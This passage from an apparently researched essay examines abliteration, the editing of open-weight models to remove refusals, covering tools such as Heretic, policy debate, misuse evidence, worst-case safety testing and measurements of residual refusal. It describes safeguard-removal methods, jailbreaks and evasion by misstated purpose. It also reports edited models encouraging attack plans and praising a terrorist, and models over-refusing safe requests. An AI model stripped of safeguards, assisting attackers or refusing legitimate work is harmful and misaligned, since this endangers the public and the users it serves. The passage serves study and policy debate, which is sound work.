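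The comparison with a search engine holds best for questions that have published answers. It holds less well when a model writes a working exploit for a particular program, since no search result contains that exploit, and even less well when an agent then uses it. Search companies also choose to leave some things out of their results, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that tools come without limits.

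The argument from power has a better-supported premise. Closed models refuse security tasks almost entirely because of filters, which whoever runs the service can lift for chosen users. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model, which can find and exploit serious software flaws, to a limited research release. But abliteration only partly addresses Weidmann's worry, because the strongest models are closed. Ordinary users still depend on the decisions of a few companies, including the Chinese developers that now publish many of the best open models.

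### Which motives need every refusal gone

A model that refuses more accurately would satisfy someone who wants to know how to kill a Python process. The low rates on XSTest suggest that developers can achieve this for simple cases. Accurate refusal is much harder where harmless and harmful requests overlap. When two of the *CyberDualEval* experts rated the same proof of concept, they disagreed about whether it was safe or risky about one time in six, so some specialists would object to any setting. Current models are also far from matching the experts' collective judgment. Opus 4.8 refused 93 percent of the less dangerous proofs of concept and 76 percent of the more dangerous ones.

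Explaining one's purpose in the prompt or system prompt is a simpler remedy, but it is unreliable. Saebo and colleagues added a sentence of context to 50 of their tasks, for instance that the user was working on a lab assignment. Three of the five models they tried hardly changed. Opus 5.5 complied with fewer safe requests, 37 percent instead of 53. GPT-5.6 Terra was as helpful as before with safe requests but refused only 21 percent of risky ones, down from 55, so the added context would have helped dishonest users.

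Vetted access, in which a provider lifts restrictions for people whose identity and work it has checked, would suit security companies, red teams and the police, because they are few, can prove who they are, and need only certain subjects unlocked. Another option is a model edited to stop refusing in only one subject. Hadetskyi and colleagues removed refusals from Kimi K2 using only cybersecurity prompts. On their own test set, the edited model refused 7 percent of harmful security requests, down from 100 percent, and still refused every request for explicit content. But its refusals of requests to violate someone's privacy also fell, to 44 percent. On prompts from standard benchmarks, security refusals fell only from 88 to 51 percent.

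Defenders of edited models object to both vetting and better calibration. Vetting takes time, and Hugging Face needed a model in the middle of an attack. Vetted users also have to send confidential material to a provider that can change its terms, and small firms and independent researchers are the most likely to fail the checks or give up on them. A novelist or someone writing erotic fiction has no credential to show. They need a company to allow such content, and better calibration doesn't help a user who disagrees with the company's decision.

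Only Hartford's ownership argument requires removing every refusal, because any refusal overrides the owner's decision. Even he expects people to add back restrictions of their own choosing. Weidmann's objection applies to all the milder remedies, since each lets a company decide which requests are reasonable or which people deserve access.

The defenders' most practical point is that a request rarely reveals the intention behind it. Hugging Face said the filters could not distinguish its investigators from an attacker, and a better-trained model would have had the same text to judge by. An edited model can't tell them apart either, but it answers both.

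## Why critics see edited models as a danger

Critics agree that a model can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, but they see this as a reason to keep refusals. A model that answers everyone will eventually answer someone who is planning violence. They add that the edit is cheap and needs no expertise, and that nobody can recall an edited model or monitor how people use it at home. They also point out that the open-weight models people edit are only months behind the best closed ones. According to SC Media, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, wants governments to treat the spread of edited models as a major national-security concern.

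### How little the edit takes

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice published a joint investigation of Heretic. According to an alert by the law firm Akerman, they found that the tool could remove a model's safeguards in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. The edited models then responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child sexual abuse material.

The Insider, in *Инструмент Heretic создал более 3500 версий ИИ-моделей Meta и Google*, names Meta's Llama 3.3 as the model that the journalists edited in ten minutes. That seems unlikely on a standard laptop, because Meta released Llama 3.3 only with 70 billion parameters, so it needs about 35 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per weight, more than most laptops have. But Heretic's developer, Weidmann, makes a similar claim about speed. He told the newspaper that he had edited Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of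 its release. By his count, people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, with over 13 million downloads in total.

Tech Against Terrorism found that edited versions of popular open-weight models appear online less than three days after the originals, CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. An edited version of one Alibaba model appeared in a day, and the researchers ran an edited copy on a laptop.

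Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, concedes in his Combating Terrorism Center commentary that the edit is less certain to work on the largest models and can make them perform worse. Young's finding that some newer models keep more of their refusals also weakens the claim that anyone can edit any model this way. The claim is weakest for the models that critics worry about most, at least until someone with more skill publishes an edited copy.

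### No recall and no record

A company can withdraw access to a closed model that a government considers a security risk, and Hadley gives Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example. Nobody can withdraw weights that a developer has already published.

A company that runs a model can also report its users. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* described a criminal case that began when Anthropic told Florida police about alleged threats in a user's conversation with Claude. No company would have seen the same words if the user had typed them into a model running on a home computer.

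Records kept by AI providers don't always help prevent an attack. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) covers more than 13,000 messages between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it identified the account and passed it to the police after learning of the shooting. The record became evidence.

NCITE (2026) says that local use is "untraceable by anyone, including law enforcement". This is slightly overstated, because chat programs often save conversations on the user's disk, where police who seize the computer may find them. But the police need some other reason to seize it first.

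Critics expect the danger to grow as open-weight models improve. The Insider puts these models six to twelve months behind the leading closed ones, though a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Hadley cites a joint British and American government evaluation in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. The evaluators also found that the safeguards on the unedited Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

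### The demonstrations in Congress

On 22 April 2026, NCITE and the House Homeland Security Committee invited members of the House to a closed-door session where they could question AI models that lacked safeguards. The committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reproduces Politico's report of the session. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

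NCITE also gave reporters the results of a test in which its researchers asked a standard model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on Washington's celebration of the country's 250th anniversary. The standard model refused, and the abliterated one produced a step-by-step plan.

The session showed that such models answer, and do so quickly, but not that the answers were right. A fluent reply about a nuclear bomb may be wrong or useless, and a lawmaker has no way to judge it. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

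Andrew Ogles, who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, told reporters that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf". In a video, he said they were available on "kind of the black market", but WYSU (2026), which carried the NPR story, notes that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. The models' availability on ordinary public websites strengthens the critics' point.

NCITE, which works under an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security, stresses in its account of the April session how easily people can get these tools (NCITE, 2026). It returned on 1 September with six researchers, eight students and seven laptop stations, this time for the whole of Congress. The stations showed models radicalising a user, proposing targets, writing propaganda and predicting the outcome of an attack. Pedro Allende, the department's under secretary for science and technology, said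 that members of Congress got more from typing the questions themselves than from any written briefing. That explains the hands-on format, which is better suited to persuading people than to measuring a risk.

### Measured compliance

Several groups have measured how readily edited models comply with harmful requests. Alice used Heretic to edit models from six families and gave each 110 dangerous prompts on weapons, malware, phishing, violent extremism and child exploitation. Orr reports that the edited models complied with 96 to 100 percent of the prompts, while the originals consistently refused. Alice sells AI safety services, so it benefits from the alarm such figures cause.

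In the summer of 2026, Tech Against Terrorism piloted its own benchmark on 27 models. Other people had stripped two of them of their safety training, and those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. In October it published results for more than 130 models, of which about three in five failed, including every abliterated one. The threshold was strict, because a single complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model. But abliteration greatly lowered the scores of individual models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before the edit and about 3 after.

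The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". How much harm edited models can cause is a separate dispute.

### Encouragement

At the September event, a congressional staffer who had just received a plan for an attack asked the model whether to go through with it, and the model answered yes. Hunter, who co-leads NCITE's work on AI, worries about this kind of encouragement. In the Tech Against Terrorism tests, an edited Llama complimented a self-declared terrorist on a plan to set up a fake charity, while the original version refused.

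Refusals can also contain useful advice. When asked how to radicalise someone, the unedited Llama suggested talking to a mental health professional, and another unedited model, Falcon3, suggested volunteering for a real charity instead of setting up a fake one. The edit removes those suggestions along with the refusals. The edited models' cheerful tone may be left over from fine-tuning, which teaches chat models to greet most requests warmly.

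Unedited models can also give dangerous advice. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT gave me chilling advice—as I simulated planning a mass shooting* (2026) describes a reporter's test of an ordinary free account. ChatGPT's safeguards held at first, but the reporter set up a second account in about a minute, and there ChatGPT offered tactical advice and praise for roughly 20 minutes before it stopped cooperating. The reporter never stated a plan to kill anyone. A user of an edited model can state such a plan openly, and the model is unlikely to refuse later.

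### The search-engine objection

Weidmann compares a language model to a search engine, which implies that refusals protect very little, since a determined person can find the same material elsewhere. Hadley calls this the standing objection and tested it in the pilot. For each prompt, his team ran equivalent automated web searches, collected what a competent person might find in a comparable period, and graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on.

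This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but a model needed only one such answer to be among the 15, and an automated search is a poor substitute for a person working for months. Only two of the 27 models were edited, so the result is mostly about language models in general. It applies to edited models because they answer more of the questions.

Hadley also expects the harm to build up over a long exchange in which a model refines a choice of target, talks the user out of a doubt, or just takes the project seriously, none of which a search engine does. He thinks the objection is wrong to assume that one decisive piece of information turns a harmless person into a dangerous one. Hunter has the same worry about long exchanges, and it remains largely a prediction.

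Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin (2026) are more cautious sceptics. As Hadley summarises them, they expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, because terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley accepts nearly all of this but says it makes edited models more worrying, because they are cheap, simple, easy to get and also hard to detect. He explains why terrorists might adopt edited models but doesn't show that they have.

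### Documented misuse of edited models

The best-known case is a claim from a pro-ISIS chat room. WXXI News reports that someone there said they had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The original report is the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, from January 2026. "Uncensored AI" is the name of an online platform, and the report doesn't show that it runs an abliterated model. The user also claimed that the paid version could give instructions for making any explosive. The organisation's researchers asked the free version for such instructions and didn't get them.

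WXXI News also reports that Alice found a cybercrime forum exchange in which one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls and another recommended Heretic. This shows that some criminals know about the tool, though not that either person used it.

Security companies have found wider interest among criminals. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a shift towards "uncensored" open-weight models, which forum users value for their privacy and predictability. Some threads exist only to rank them. But ReliaQuest's use of "uncensored" also covers models that weren't abliterated, including the Dolphin family, which Hartford made by fine-tuning.

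Cyberoo's *LLM attack workflows* names an abliterated version of GLM-5 that users of one hacking forum rated highly. Users there complained that uncensored models invent functions, write code that doesn't compile, and need expensive hardware. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* also describes such models as having "limited viability" for criminals because of the resources they require. All three companies sell security services, and their reports describe what people write on forums, not attacks traced to an edited model.

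ReliaQuest's conclusion partly favours the critics. If refusals push criminals from the best closed models to weaker uncensored ones, they do some good even when criminals can evade them. However, sellers on the same forums offer another way around refusals. They advertise accounts that AI companies reserve for vetted security teams, for $140 to $600.

In October, Tech Against Terrorism reported no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it had studied, apart from one extremist chatbot. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that research shows people shouldn't equate "abliterated" with "harmful". Jernite cited Hugging Face's use of open-weight models in its own investigation as an example of work that refusals can prevent.

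### Misuse of language models in general

There is much more evidence of misuse of AI in general than of edited models in particular. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers AI of every kind, so it isn't a count of harm by edited models. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, cites findings that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda and attack planning. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* reports that Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and allege that he used AI. None of these accounts identifies an edited model.

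A person can get harmful help from a chatbot without editing its weights. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. In Hadley's pilot, changing the stated purpose of a request from harm to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. So someone willing to lie can get much of what the edit provides. Critics can reply that a company can correct its chatbot after such a test, and that the user of an edited model doesn't have to lie.

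### How little anyone can see

Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. Heretic appeared only in late 2025, so few cases involving it would have reached a court by now even if misuse were common.

The known cases are also skewed towards hosted chatbots, whose operators keep records and sometimes give them to the police. A plot prepared with a local model would reach the tracker only if investigators recovered the conversation from a computer or the person talked about it. Alice's forum find and the chat-room claim were discovered because someone wrote about AI where researchers were reading.

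## The view that a model's abilities matter more than its refusals

Because so few cases of misuse come to light, some researchers and developers assess the danger by measuring what a model is able to do. They reason that anyone can remove refusals from open weights, so a developer should assume that someone will, and should publish the weights only if the model would be acceptable without refusals. On this view, whether a model is safe to release depends on whether it can give useful help with a weapon, not on how reliably it refuses.

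Google and Meta estimated the possible harms of Gemma and Llama 3 by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe only the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one.

### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI tried this approach on gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considers whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability on the company's own risk scale, either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also considers whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model reaches High in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in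 creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attack by a skilled group with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such a group could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on capture-the-flag puzzles, which are security exercises from hacking competitions. Abliteration only removes refusals, so the test covers a much stronger attacker than someone running Heretic at home.

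Refusal rates can mislead readers about what a model is able to do. On one set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent, according to an automatic grader. However, the tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two models performed about equally on average.

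The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused any of these tasks, so refusals did not limit its performance. Its failures mostly came from problems such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or stopping too soon.

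OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI's researchers also found that on most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. They had not given those other models the same extra training, so the comparison understates what attackers could already do with them, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

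A weakness of the test is that the team may not have gotten everything out of the model that an attacker could. They used small training sets and simple software around the model, and they point out that other researchers have raised scores with more elaborate software. The test shows only what one team managed in the time it had, whereas attackers can work on published weights for years. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though it brought in SecureBio for some of the testing.

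Comparing each release with the models already available can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If every new open model scores three points above the best earlier one on some dangerous skill, no single release looks like a large step, but ten of them raise the level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

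If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. A model that never learned it still cannot provide it after an edit stops its refusals. FailSpy's edited Phi-3, which stopped refusing but still could not produce the material, may have been an accidental example.

OpenAI filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such cut. After the same training to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no clear effect.

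Removing much more of it can work. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to review some of them and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

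The researchers tested the filtered models on a public set of questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On this one, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, while guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

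The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier protections had failed within a few hundred. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics.

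The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text can also read it without a model. This is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if the reader needs help understanding or applying the information.

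The team's models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. A much larger model might be able to work out some missing facts from general biology. Cybersecurity is probably harder to filter than biology, because repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it. Several large developers have said they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had published exactly what it removed or how well the filter worked.

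Filtering also affects the people described earlier who want edited models for legitimate work. A biologist can get around an unreasonable refusal by editing the model or switching to another, but if the model never learned the subject, the biologist has to supply the missing material or find another model.

### Whether a willing model is also an able one

The case for judging models by ability depends on the assumption that removing refusals doesn't by itself make a model good at harmful tasks. Young writes that "compliance is also not competence" and cites three studies in support, but the evidence in those studies is weaker than the phrase suggests.

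Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, measured willingness and ability separately in three Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They projected the refusal direction out of the activations while the models ran, without editing the weights. They tested the models on 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing flawed code, and 10 misuse requests. The average score on the defensive tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of misuse requests the models complied with rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

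The second figure means that about 14 of 30 answers across three models counted as unsafe, up from 3. An answer counted as unsafe if the model didn't refuse and wrote something that read like a procedure, whether or not it would work. The experiment measured ability and willingness on different sets of prompts, so it doesn't show how good the newly unlocked answers were.

The score on defensive tasks also had little room to rise, because the original models refused only 17 percent of them. If refusals scored zero, the models' answers to the rest averaged about 0.55, so ending every refusal would have raised the overall score to about that level. After the projection, the models still refused 11 percent of the tasks. Removing a random direction had the same effect on refusals and gave a score of 0.47, so most of the small gain could be noise. The results also depended on the prompts. On a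 smaller set, the projection lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.61 to 0.53, but on the full set it raised the score from 0.39 to 0.54.

Fine-tuning the models on 240 examples of security work raised the average score much more, to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. Small models may therefore be able to gain the missing ability with little training. However, rules scored the answers against a rubric, so the fine-tuned models may partly have learned what a good answer looks like. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, the original model passed one and the fine-tuned version passed two.

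Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, tested both refusal and ability on the same task. They wanted flawed programs for training software that detects security flaws. They gave three coding models from the Qwen 2.5 family 70 safe Python programs (20 longer web applications and 50 short snippets) and asked them to introduce a specified, well-known flaw into each. The models did this three times before abliteration and three times after. Three automatic checkers looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers reviewed every program a checker flagged.

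| Model size | Programs | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | web applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion | short snippets | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion | web applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion | short snippets | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion | web applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion | short snippets | 100% | 0% | 97% |

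The edit removed nearly all refusals at every model size, but the smallest model still failed at least half the time. It sometimes copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code. Abliteration couldn't improve its results because few of its failures had been refusals.

Refusal was almost the only thing limiting the two larger models. The unedited 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on about 81 percent of the web applications it agreed to work on, and the edited version succeeded on 90 percent of all the applications. The largest model went from refusing every task to succeeding nearly every time. Carleo and colleagues conclude that the edit releases ability a model already has and doesn't create any.

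The task was easy, since the flaw appears in any introduction to the subject. On harder tasks, a model would presumably have to be larger before not refusing was enough for it to succeed. The study covers one family of models, one type of flaw and one programming language. The researchers also ran copies compressed to four bits per weight, which may have reduced the smallest model's performance most, and they counted any flaw that all three checkers missed as a failure by the model.

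### Accuracy lost to jailbreaks

A way around refusals can also damage the answers themselves. To measure this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided harmful questions, whose answers are hard to grade. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology instead. Then they used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers, and compared the accuracy with that of the original model. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy lost:

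$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Only the questions that the jailbroken model answered count towards its accuracy. The original Llama 3.1 70B solved about 94 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. If a jailbroken copy solved 8 percent of those it answered, the tax, or share of the original accuracy lost, would be $(94 - 8)/94$, or about 91 percent. The worst jailbreaks had losses of up to 92 percent. Some attacks that got answers about equally often differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. Larger models did not lose less, even at 405 billion parameters.

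The researchers didn't test abliteration, but their results don't suggest that it would greatly reduce a model's accuracy. The jailbreaks that reduced accuracy most used another model to rewrite the request repeatedly, which can distort the question. Fine-tuning away the refusals and filling the prompt with examples of compliance both largely preserved accuracy. Abliteration is more like fine-tuning, since the user can ask the question plainly. But in most of these experiments the researchers had just added the refusals themselves, and those may be easier to remove without damage than a developer's own safety training. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the team tested with its own safeguards, lost up to 26 percent of its accuracy on mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful.

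### Why weak small models don't settle the question

Most of the evidence that willing models fail comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers can run them cheaply. These are far less capable than the best open-weight models of 2026. Carleo and colleagues' results suggest that as models grow, willing models can become able to comply over a short range of sizes, at least for easy tasks.

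Better software around a model also helps. *AVIATOR* (2025) describes a workflow that does a similar job, inserting flaws into code, in several steps. The workflow raised the success rate at every model size. In the same experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model compressed to two bits per weight fit in about 16 gigabytes of memory and succeeded on 92 percent of one test set and 79 percent of another. An uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model needed slightly more memory and succeeded on 75 and 53 percent. Someone with an ordinary graphics card may therefore be able to run a more capable edited model than the card's memory would seem to allow.

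Open models also trail closed ones fairly closely. O'Brien and colleagues, citing work from 2024, put the usual lag at six to twelve months, and the International AI Safety Report similarly estimates less than a year. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025, as High in biology. If open models trail by six to twelve months in biology too, some would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. The lag in general ability may not apply to biology, particularly for developers who filter their data. But a test that cleared an open model in August 2025 offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

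The change is easier to see in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model got through a simulated network without hints. In the 2026 government evaluation that Hadley cites, Kimi K3 completed on average just over half the steps of a cyberattack, though it still lagged well behind the best American systems. The results aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and the second gives credit for partial progress. Wallace and colleagues expected this kind of progress, and wrote that even small open models might eventually reach High if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace.

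Refusals offer little protection when a model isn't capable of much. In Carleo and colleagues' experiment, they made the biggest difference in the most capable model, which could do nearly everything it declined. To critics such as Hadley, this makes refusals worth protecting as models improve. Someone who judges models by ability would reply that a safeguard a home user can delete is most dangerous to rely on in a highly capable model, and that the developer should keep such a model's weights private. OpenAI didn't have to make that choice after its test, because it decided that its model was below the threshold.

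Tests of ability also leave out harms that require little skill. OpenAI tested for severe harm in biology and cybersecurity, but a model that passes those tests can still write harassing messages or sexual material about real people. The encouragement that worries Hunter doesn't require expert knowledge either, since a small model that knows nothing useful about explosives can still tell a lonely user that the plan is a good one.

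## How completely refusals disappear

Abliteration removes nearly all refusals in some tests and none in others, although people who evaluate the capabilities of open-weight models assume that anyone can remove them. Alice measured compliance of 96 to 100 percent after using Heretic on six families of models, and some publishers of edited models report no refusals. Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested the edit under more controlled conditions in November 2026 and got much less uniform results. On Google's Gemma-4-31B, one method cut the share of refused harmful prompts from 89.3 to 0.6 percent, and another did not reduce it at all.

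### Five pairs of models under one budget

Heretic's developer claimed that ordinary abliteration often fails on the newest models and that arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) does better. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. The four main pairs come from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families, and their models have 22 to 32 billion parameters. In these pairs, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. The fifth pair consists of smaller Qwen models with 7 and 4 billion parameters.

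He used Heretic 2.0 to edit every model separately with ARA and three direction-based methods: difference-in-means, MPOA combined with projection, and a version of the self-organising-map method (SOM). He also edited the small pair with a fifth method, which looks for the direction in a different representation of the model's activations, bringing the total to 42 edited models.

The four main methods used the same 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, with the 100-trial budget and KL cap of 0.1 described earlier.

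Young's final test used 972 harmful prompts that he had kept out of the search. Of these, 772 came from four public collections, and 200 were requests for malicious code that he had compiled. Each model wrote one answer of up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, then labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused. For an edited model, this percentage is the residual refusal.

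| Model | Before editing | Difference-in-means | MPOA | SOM | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
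| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 |

Averaged over all the models, editing cut refusals from about 80 percent of the prompts to about 32 percent. MPOA left the fewest refusals on five of the ten models, ARA on four and SOM on one. Plain difference-in-means left more than half of the prompts refused on five models, including four of the five newer releases. It is the closest to the 2024 method, but Heretic leaves the embedding matrix unedited and chooses the editing strength by search.

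### Newer models against older ones

None of the four main pairs showed the pattern Young had expected, in which the newer model keeps more of its refusals under every method.

The OLMo pair came closest to what Heretic's developer had described. The two original models refused about equally often, but after the three direction-based edits the newer one refused 37 percentage points more, on average, than the older one. After MPOA, OLMo 2 refused 3.6 percent of prompts and Olmo 3.1 refused 65.0 percent. ARA worked about equally well on both. In the Mistral Small pair, refusal rates after the direction-based edits differed by about one point on average. In the Qwen pair, ARA did much worse on the newer model, the opposite of what one would expect from the developer's claim.

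Some of the differences existed before any edit. The unedited newer Qwen and Mistral models refused 13 and 18 points more, respectively, than their predecessors. After direction-based edits, the newer large Qwen model refused 11 points more than the older one, so the gap had not grown.

The choice of test prompts also changed which of the two Gemma models kept more refusal after direction-based edits. Overall, the newer model kept about 5 points more than the older one. It kept 49 points more on Young's own malicious-code prompts but 7 points less on the public collections.

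### Chance in the search

Heretic's search begins with 30 random trials and uses their results to choose the rest, so a different random seed, the number that fixes those random choices, leads to a different edit. Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a second seed, and residual refusal changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. ARA had left the newer small model refusing 14 points more than the older one with the first seed, but the gap was zero with the second.

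Young ran only one search per method on each of the larger models, so he had to assume that their results vary as much as the small models' did. On that assumption, the result of one search has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points, and the difference between two searches has one of $\sqrt{2} \times 9.2 \approx 13$ points. Young treated a difference as larger than chance only if it exceeded twice that, about 26 points. Five of the 16 differences between older and newer models were large enough. If results vary less when refusal is close to 0 or 100 percent, which is also plausible, only the difference for MPOA on OLMo was.

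Another possible weakness of the OLMo finding is that the Allen Institute for AI made both OLMo and the judge, WildGuard, and trained OLMo partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, used as a second judge, gave a similar gap of 32 points instead of 37, so the finding does not depend on WildGuard.

Young's evidence therefore supports the developer's claim in one pair, supports it more weakly in Gemma, and does not support it in the other two main pairs. He did not preregister the study and added several analyses after seeing the results.

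### Public edited models

Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, covering five of his ten originals. Four of them refused less often than his own best edit of the same model. The lowest refusal rate among the published edits of Qwen3.8-27B was 1.4 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for his best, and for Olmo-3.1-32B it was 0.7 percent, compared with 10.8 percent. These four models' answers to harmless prompts differed more from the originals' answers than those of his edits did, but their average benchmark scores had changed by less than a point.

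An edit can therefore leave as little refusal as his figures show, and possibly less. They come from one tool, run for 100 trials under a strict cap on side effects, and people who accept more change to the model can remove more refusals. Each of the four larger new releases now has an edited copy that refuses at most 4 percent of these prompts. The differences between generations matter much less to someone who downloads an edited copy than to someone running the tool.

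### What a claim of "zero refusals" can hide

The publisher of one of the eight models, an ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B, reported no refusals on 100 prompts. In Young's test the same model refused 26.4 percent of prompts. His own two ARA searches on Qwen3.8-27B, with the same default settings, ended with 59 and 63 refusals per 100 on the publisher's prompts. He did not rerun the publisher's exact trial, so he cannot say why the results differed so much. His other measurements suggest several ways a count of zero can arise.

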